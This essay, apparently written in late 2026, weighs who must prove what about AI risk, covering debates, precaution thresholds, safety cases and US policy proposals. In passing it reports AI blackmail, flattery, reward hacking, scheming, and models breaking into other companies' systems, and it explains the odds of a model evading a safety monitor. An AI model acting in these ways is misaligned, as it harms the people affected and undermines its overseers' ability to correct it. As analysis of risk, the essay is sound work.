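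Ngo strongly disagrees. He thinks nobody understands the space of goals nearly well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. He considers the argument circular, because it assumes that goals normally have no limits and then concludes that limited goals are very hard to produce. He offers himself as a counterexample, since he is a general intelligence and can want to put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe.

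Kokotajlo answered that Ngo might be harmless only because he shares human values or lacks power. Suppose Ngo woke up in the body of a giant robot, built by foolish aliens who ordered him to put a berry on a plate. If he could easily overpower the aliens and rescue his friends on Earth, he would not bother with the berry. This weakens the counterexample, but we still don't know which goals training produces.

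The planet example is convincing because people know what would count as a match, and know of nothing that copies Earth's coastlines onto other planets. If a map has 100 squares, each either land or water, there are about 10³⁰ possible maps. Only one matches Earth exactly, but nearly all of them have at least 20 squares of land. Applying the example to AI requires knowing whether a good outcome is more like an exact match or more like having at least 20 squares of land. Unlike planet formation, training also copies something from human writing and judgements, however imperfectly. Kokotajlo would have to show that good outcomes are a tiny share of the possibilities and that training does not aim anywhere near them. Ngo would also need evidence if he claimed that safe, limited goals are common, but he can reject Kokotajlo's conclusion without claiming that.

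By the end their views were fairly close. Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance that the classic arguments had moved people too far, and Ngo agreed that they had moved people in the right direction. Kokotajlo was also glad to see the field turning from arguments about the burden of proof to a more rigorous understanding of AI.

### Constraining the necessary axes

In an essay for a general audience, the writer Duncan Sabien represented an AI as a shape that has to pass a test, and observed that a great many odd shapes would pass it equally well. When critics questioned this, he said that it is sensible to start by assuming that nobody knows how to choose the right training data. He argued that, as in computer security, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that developers have "constrained all the necessary axes", and that people who doubt this claim do not have to demonstrate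 exhaustively that the AI is unsafe.

Security experts reason this way because an attacker needs only one way in. Someone who declares a house secure must have checked every door and window, but a doubter only has to find one that is open. Sabien is right that anyone who claims to know how to build a safe superintelligence has a similar burden. In CoinRun, leaving a single feature, the coin's position, unvaried during training was enough for the agent to learn the wrong goal.

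If developers fail to constrain some aspect of a network's behaviour, dangerous behaviour is possible, but that does not show it will occur. Training still has to settle the behaviour somehow, and the result depends on inductive biases. Zack Davis, who also took part in the discussion, insisted that Sabien had to account for these biases. Davis was not sceptical about the danger, and had given copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to two mathematics professors. But he thought the shapes were misleading, because training favours simple functions, so the shapes that pass the test are not equally likely. Someone in Sabien's position therefore has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be dangerous.

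Davis added that if training were as unpredictable as the shapes suggest, it would be hard to understand how developers produce useful chatbots. He cited experiments in which researchers could move gradually from one trained model to another without the loss rising much along the way. In other experiments, models trained on different data learned internal representations so similar that one model could use another's. These results suggest that training is more regular than people might have guessed 20 years ago, though they do not show which goals a more capable AI would have.

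Sabien accepted that the bias towards simplicity is real and a reason for a little more hope, but thought it too weak to solve the problem. Another participant, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, asked why the simplest functions should happen to be safe. Davis had not said that they were, and he expected the danger to grow as AIs began training other AIs on data that no person had time to check. He was objecting to the argument, which he thought was bad even if its conclusion was true.

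Sabien can say that developers have failed to prove their case without knowing anything about inductive biases, but he needs to know about them to say that the AI will probably turn out in a way its developers did not want.

### The charge that the warning is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. They want predictions that follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence, but they think a theory of deep learning should make testable predictions about the systems that come before one. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make such capable ones friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

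In their online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares list as evidence six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and argue that these are what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human failings, which fit a theory of "human drives" better. A commenter on their essay adds that researchers noticed similar failures long ago. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles.

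An observation supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the observation less likely. If reward hacking was familiar by 1998, finding more of it does little to show that AIs have alien preferences. Nor does the blackmail clearly favour the theory that AIs have human drives, because blackmail is useful for many purposes and an AI with alien preferences could also resort to it.

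Another commenter defends reasoning from structure, arguing that some dangerous behaviours will not appear, or will be trivial to counter, until AI systems are very capable. If someone can describe how an AI could deceive the people training it, the commenter considers that a reason for concern even if current models cannot do it. The commenter also complains that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

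Structural arguments are a legitimate kind of evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, and the calculation is convincing because the engineer has tested the strength of steel. Barnett and colleagues find roughly this kind of testing missing. An argument about deception similarly depends on whether training gives an AI long-term goals and whether the AI can recognise when deception would serve them. Researchers can look for signs of both in weaker systems, even if they cannot safely test the conclusion itself.

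If a theory that fits everything gives friendly behaviour in today's chatbots the same probability as a more optimistic theory does, that behaviour doesn't favour either theory. Anyone who is very confident in the first needs other grounds for that confidence.

Even so, a sceptic who concluded that AI is safe because nobody can test the warning would be arguing from ignorance. Barnett and colleagues make their own forecast, that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI, such as flattery and reward hacking. Their evidence comes from systems that people could still correct, so they also have to show that it applies to a system that could resist correction.

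### Different tolerances for uncertainty

Some apparent disagreements about AI arise because people follow different conventions for reporting what they believe. Some people report what their picture of the world implies, while others first allow for the possibility that it is wrong. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo uses the term "Knightian uncertainty" for possible flaws or gaps in that picture that one cannot account for directly. Ngo's example is someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. They could have listed every science they knew or could imagine and still not have thought of computer science.

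Someone might announce a 90% probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and a listener might reply that nobody can forecast the future well enough to justify that number. Both might then become frustrated before they have discussed any reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

He advises people to talk about their own model where possible. Listeners can examine "I see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive" whatever they think about forecasting, while "we're all going to die" invites an argument about how anyone could know. People who make direct claims about the world should word them so that they would still be accurate with a larger or smaller allowance for error, for example by adding "probably". Those who give a number should say how much allowance it includes.

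Ngo also notices that people's views about the burden of proof can distort the probabilities they report. Suppose someone gives catastrophe 30% and safety 20%, and leaves 50% unassigned because they might be asking the wrong question. To report a single number, people often count the unassigned part against whichever side they think has the burden of proof. The same evidence then gives a 30% probability of catastrophe if the burden is on those who warn of it, and 80% if it is on those who promise safety. Ngo calls this practice unprincipled, and it is part of why he advises against reporting probabilities on such subjects.

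A commenter on the essay warns against assuming that more uncertainty must mean less danger. Suppose a model of the future gives catastrophe a probability of 90% and has a 70% chance of being sound. If q is the probability of catastrophe in case the model is flawed, then

total probability = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × q

If a forecasting model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and we are 70% confident in the model, our overall estimate depends on how likely catastrophe is if the model fails. If that chance is 10%, the overall estimate is 66%, but if it is 90%, the estimate stays at 90%. A sceptic who says that nobody can forecast such things has given a reason to distrust the model, but to bring the estimate down, the sceptic also needs a reason to expect safety when the model fails.

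The table shows the evidence that each claim would need.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours, however people train it | Yudkowsky and Soares | Proof that nearly all the goals training could really produce are bad ones, for every training method |
| Spontaneous scheming has a probability of 0.1% or less | Belrose and Pope | Inductive biases that strongly disfavour schemers, measured in capable systems, and hardly any chance of error |
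| AI will not be fine by default | Kokotajlo | Knowledge of how small the safe region of goals is and how training selects from it |
| The main future risks resemble failures already seen | Barnett and colleagues | Reasons to expect that AI able to resist correction will fail in the same ways |
| Advanced AI is safe because developers have constrained everything that matters | Any developer who asserts it | A list of the relevant features, reasons to think it complete, and tests of each |
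| Developers have not yet made that case | Sabien | One important feature that they have left unconstrained |
| People should worry about scheming | Carlsmith | A plausible way for training to produce it, and no strong evidence of anything that prevents it |
| Current research cannot settle whether AI can scheme | *Lessons from a Chimp* | Specific faults in the existing studies |

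## Deciding how far possible catastrophe shifts the burden

A family can reasonably buy a smoke alarm even if they believe their house almost certainly won't burn down, because an alarm is cheap and a fire could kill them. Likewise, a probability of AI catastrophe can justify precautions even when it is far too low to support the claim that a catastrophe will happen. The presumption of risk, which treats a system as dangerous until it is shown to be safe enough, is a rule for making such decisions. But whether a precaution is justified also depends on how much people must give up for it, which is why the same family wouldn't stop living in a house to avoid a fire.

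### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against holding AI back in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He thinks nobody can foresee what AI will lead to, just as nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about AI make people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated future would hold together.

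Cowen then raises an objection to his own view, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever anyone decides about AI, so he thinks the question is whether people will get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI could make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to human survival and prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might let China develop it first. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some.

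In a podcast interview that he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of an uncertain risk. He therefore places the burden of proof on them both for their claim about the risk and for the decision about how to respond.

### Alexander's reply

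The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where the essay first appeared. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument in the essay by considering what Cowen might have meant.

Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so the probability should stay low without strong evidence. Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We have no record of earlier visits to tell us how often they end in disaster, and he thinks the same is true of AI more intelligent than people. One could compare AI to a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity, or to about a dozen occasions when a cleverer human species replaced an older one.

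If Cowen meant that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, his argument implies that people could make the starship safer by thinking of more reasons for its visit, such as trade or missionary work. He may instead have meant that a danger can be dismissed until it is proved. Alexander responds with the example of doctors who assured the public that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

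These are good replies to Cowen's statement that all the possibilities are distant. Alexander is less convincing when he adds that a totally uncertain person should give any statement a probability of 50%. That is the principle of indifference again, and it has the same problem with lists that he found in the starship example. He estimates a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but he presents this as the result of much thought rather than of total uncertainty.

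Alexander's reply answers only half of Cowen's argument. Cowen expects great disruption, accepts that extinction is possible and recommends going ahead because the alternative is uncertain too. He never says that AI will be fine. Alexander quotes the passages about prediction and the conclusion that "we should take the plunge", but leaves out the plane and the claim that the quiet period is ending anyway. The closest he comes to that claim is a joke that American society is so good at strangling innovation that it may at last have found a problem suited to its talents.

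The omitted argument also has weaknesses. Two options can both be uncertain without being equally dangerous. If an airport is about to close for good, the passengers all have to leave, but they can still prefer a plane that mechanics have inspected to one departing now. Similarly, the end of a quiet period doesn't settle how fast companies should build AI or how much they should test it first.

Cowen also needs forecasts to show that going ahead is better. He predicts that AI will help with other dangers, that it will favour America and that countries will not cooperate. Radical agnosticism should make these predictions as doubtful as predictions of doom. His prediction about cooperation already looks too sweeping. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.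 A hotline is much less than a treaty, so Cowen may still be right about larger agreements. But if he can use forecasts about China, those who warn of risk can use forecasts about AI, and both sides then have to compare how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain precaution, and p′ the probability if somebody does. The catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the precaution costs C. Taking it lowers the expected loss from pL to p′L, so it is worth taking when

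(p − p′)L > C

If the precaution halves the probability, p′ is p/2, and the condition becomes

p > 2C/L

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the precaution saves 0.5 on average and costs 1, so it isn't worth taking. If the probability is 5%, it saves 25 and is well worth taking. If the loss is 10,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 0.1% because it saves 5.

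The larger loss changed the answer, although nobody knew any less. Ignorance alone has no such effect. One engineer might know from long records that a machine explodes in one year out of 1,000. Another, with a new machine, might think there is a 90% chance that it can't explode and a 10% chance that it explodes in one year out of 100. Both should put the probability of an explosion next year at 0.1%, so the calculation leads both to the same decision about a precaution for that year. Ignorance alone is therefore an incomplete argument for caution, just as it is for going ahead.

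If a precaution is cheap, even large disagreements about probability may not matter. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less. The two figures describe different events, but someone who gave catastrophe either a 25% or a 0.1% chance would pay 1 to halve the chance of losing 10,000. Someone whose estimate was far below 0.1% might not. If the same precaution cost 100 and the loss was 1,000, it would be worth buying only if the probability of catastrophe was above 20%. Someone who put the probability at 25% would still pay, but someone who put it at 5% would refuse.

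Ignorance of how networks generalise affects how much a precaution can achieve. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, a precaution that has a cost of 1 and removes only 1% of the danger is worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. Developers often can't tell how effective their safety training will be in situations unlike those it covered, as Anthropic found with its test-like dilemmas. So the ignorance that makes people want precautions also makes some precautions less valuable. It matters less for precautions that would work whatever the network was trying to do, such as limiting its access to other computers.

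It also matters who would suffer the loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 1,000, but the company responsible could lose only the 50 that it is worth. The same precaution, which costs 1 and halves the danger, is worthwhile for the company only if the probability of catastrophe is above 2/50, or 4%, while society's threshold is 0.2%. At a probability of 1%, a purely self-interested company would skip a precaution that everyone else should want. This is a reason to make developers give evidence of safety to somebody outside the company. Making them liable for the damage would help too, but they cannot pay more than they own, and nobody could sue them after human extinction.

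### When there is only a range of probabilities

The evidence often does not justify a single value of p. Suppose it supports only a range from 0.1% to 50%, and a precaution again costs 1 and halves the chance of losing 1,000. At the bottom of the range, the expected loss is 1 without the precaution and 1.5 with it, including its cost. At the top, it is 500 without the precaution and 251 with it.

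Comparing expected values requires weighting different parts of the range, but the weights need not be exact. If only the two ends get any weight, the precaution is worth taking as long as the top end gets more than about 0.2%, so a person would have to be nearly certain of the lowest figure to refuse it.

Under one worst-case rule, we judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Comparing 500 with 251 here favours the precaution. Another rule is based on regret, the amount by which an option does worse than the best alternative at the same probability. Taking the precaution can cause a regret of at most 0.5, while skipping it can cause a regret of 249.

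These rules can disagree when the precaution is expensive. If it costs 200, the expected loss at the top of the range is 450 with the precaution and 500 without it, so judging by the least favourable probability still favours taking it. But the largest possible regret is now 199.5 for taking it and 50 for skipping it, so minimising the largest regret favours skipping it. An expected-value calculation would favour taking the precaution only if the top of the range got at least about 80% of the weight.

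The simplest worst-case rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it strangely rejects the precaution, because the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without it and 1,001 with it, since the catastrophe may happen anyway. By the same reasoning, nobody should buy a smoke alarm, because a house with an alarm can still burn down and kill everyone inside.

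Judging by the least favourable probability in a range leads to caution only when the top of the range is high enough. If the range ran from 0.01% to 0.15%, all of it would lie below the 0.2% threshold for the cheap precaution, and every rule described here would count against taking it. The top of the range therefore needs supporting evidence, because otherwise anyone could block a decision by naming a frightening number.

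Another option is to keep the existing policy unless every probability in the range favours a change. With a range from 0.1% to 50%, this rule lets a company release its model if release is already the normal practice, but not if withholding is. The burden of proof therefore matters when the range spans the threshold. It hardly matters when the whole range lies on one side, because the evidence already settles what to do.

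### The costs of waiting

Holding AI back can also kill people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that a year's delay would cost 20 million lives that earlier cures would have saved. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

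20 million/8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

So the calculation should include the harm from delay, which raises the threshold for precaution but doesn't remove it. Amodei himself concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

Delay might even increase the danger if it lets somebody less careful take the lead. If a careful company's delay lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe by two percentage points but raises a rival's by three, everyone is worse off. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff observes that companies which put safety first risk falling behind, but he concludes that the same safeguards should apply to every company. That answers the objection within one country, but answering Cowen's worry about China would require either an agreement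 or good evidence that the rival is too far behind to benefit from the delay.

### Precaution against everything

Critics of precaution also complain that it would forbid everything. Almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, and so could almost any attempt to prevent one. A ban on AI might stop scientists from finding the cure for the next pandemic, so a rule against any action that could end in catastrophe would forbid both releasing an AI and banning it. Cowen mocks precaution by imagining someone who objects to the discovery of fire because everything will burn.

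The threshold avoids this problem in most cases because it depends on p − p′, the difference a precaution makes. If a harm is merely conceivable, nobody can say whether acting or refraining makes it more likely, so the difference is zero as far as anyone knows. There is more evidence about AI. Networks have pursued goals nobody intended, and Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during an exercise. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they suggest that limiting a model's access would reduce the danger.

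The answer is less satisfactory when the imagined losses are enormous. If L is a trillion times C, a precaution that halves the danger passes the test even when the probability of catastrophe is two in a trillion. Nobody can tell such a probability from zero, or know that the precaution wouldn't raise it. People who count every future generation among the victims of extinction soon reach losses this large. Their argument is much stronger if it also works with a probability that someone can defend and a loss limited to people now alive.

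### Learning by using

Barnett and colleagues argue that companies learn to control AI by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. If so, a precaution that prevents release would also stop people from gaining the knowledge they lack.

Some of that knowledge is available before release. Suppose a safe model is worth 100, a harmful one would cost 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the model is harmful. Releasing it now is worth

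0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Now suppose that a test costing 5, including the delay, would catch 80% of harmful models and never reject a safe one. The chance of releasing a harmful model falls to 1%, and testing first is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 80

Releasing the model immediately is worthwhile, but testing it first is better. If the test caught only 5% of harmful models, however, testing first would be worth 42.5, less than immediate release. The objection is therefore strongest when tests are so unlike real use that developers learn very little from them.

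Even then, a company can learn from real use without giving a model to everyone. It can start with a few users and few powers, and keep the model on its own computers so that it can still withdraw access. It can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Gradual deployment is valuable as long as people can still correct the mistakes it reveals.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

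Developers who have to justify a release can write a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from an overall claim, for example that a model running with certain tools and safeguards has less than a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and reviewers look for gaps. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

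Without a theory of how networks generalise, developers should write safety cases that depend as little as possible on predicting what a network will do off-distribution.

Developers may be able to avoid the question of how a network generalises by showing that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A program that can only label photographs of skin as healthy or diseased might make dangerous mistakes, but it can't seize power, whatever it learned in training. The evidence has to come from tests that draw out everything the system can do. This argument gets harder to make as models improve, and AP describes today's leading models as solving complex problems independently and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

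A developer can also assume that the network will try to cause harm and argue that safeguards would stop it. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts, and the developer shuts the model down the first time it catches one. A model that tries at every opportunity then has about a 1% chance of succeeding before the shutdown, if one success is all it needs. If the developer only blocked each attempt and let the model continue, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would be

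1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Neither calculation requires any knowledge of the model's goals. But the monitor has to be just as good at catching unfamiliar attempts, and it may itself be a neural network whose behaviour is equally hard to predict. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. The facts about the setting also have to be right. A safety case for Anthropic's hacking exercises might well have assumed that the models had no internet access, which turned out to be false.

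Another approach is to reduce the number of unfamiliar situations. The developer can limit a network to certain tasks and pass unusual requests to a person. Suppose that 99.9% of the tasks it still receives are familiar, with a measured failure rate of 0.01%, and the reviewers assume that it fails at every unfamiliar one. The overall failure rate is at most

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.11%

Nearly all of this comes from the one task in a thousand that nobody could test. Halving the number of unfamiliar tasks would therefore help far more than halving the failure rate on familiar ones. Developers would still need to recognise which tasks are unfamiliar, and CoinRun shows that a situation can look ordinary in every respect except the one that matters.

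A case that relies on the network having good aims is the hardest to make, because reviewers can accept good test results and successful forecasts as evidence only about situations similar to those tested.

This partly answers the complaint that demanding evidence of safety would ban AI development completely. It would do so if developers had to prove how a network behaves in every possible situation. But if a system only has to be safe enough for a specified use, developers can already make a respectable case for one with modest abilities or narrow permissions. The presumption of risk would mainly hold back very capable systems with wide freedom to act, which are also the systems that those who warn of risk fear most.

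### Who has to show what in late 2026

No general AI law yet requires developers in the United States to get federal approval. An executive order of June 2, 2026 tells agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the framework may be less voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks that a proposal to make approval compulsory would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

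In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, which AP describes as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that officials and companies agreed on December 3. By the end of December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These steps will produce more evidence, but none of them obliges a company to withhold a model if the evidence is weak.

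Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced the same day, would change that. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. It comes closest to writing the presumption of risk into law, though its strictness would depend on how much evidence the regulator demanded. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government safety standards before companies used them even internally, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

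Small details, such as a deadline, can reverse the burden. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to submit evidence by giving the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and generally follow its recommendations. The agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. If it missed the deadline, MeriTalk reports, the developer could go ahead, so a slow review would favour the developer.

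The AI Kill Switch Act would leave more of the work to the government. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into another company's platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others, while the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

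Representative Pramila Jayapal would go furthest in the other direction. Her proposed framework, which is not yet a bill, is described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would need a public charter to operate, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities.

Company policy still decides most cases. Amodei writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely but would stop if it no longer believed this. This leaves the burden of proof on those who warn of danger, and lets the developer judge whether their evidence is good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. The complaint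 is fair, since that claim needs to be proved too.

Amodei does want the law to require more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before companies train advanced models, government power to block unsafe ones, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to develop its successor. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 shows that a company may support a longer wait for everyone than it is willing to adopt alone.

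| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What happens if the evidence is missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | The developer may release the model, at least on paper |
| White House accord | In force, voluntary | The developer may release the model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | The developer may not release the model |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | The developer may release the model once the government misses its deadline |
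| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | The system keeps running until the government orders otherwise |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Not yet a bill | The developer may not release a high-risk system |
| Anthropic's own policy | In force, voluntary | Development continues, with a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next |
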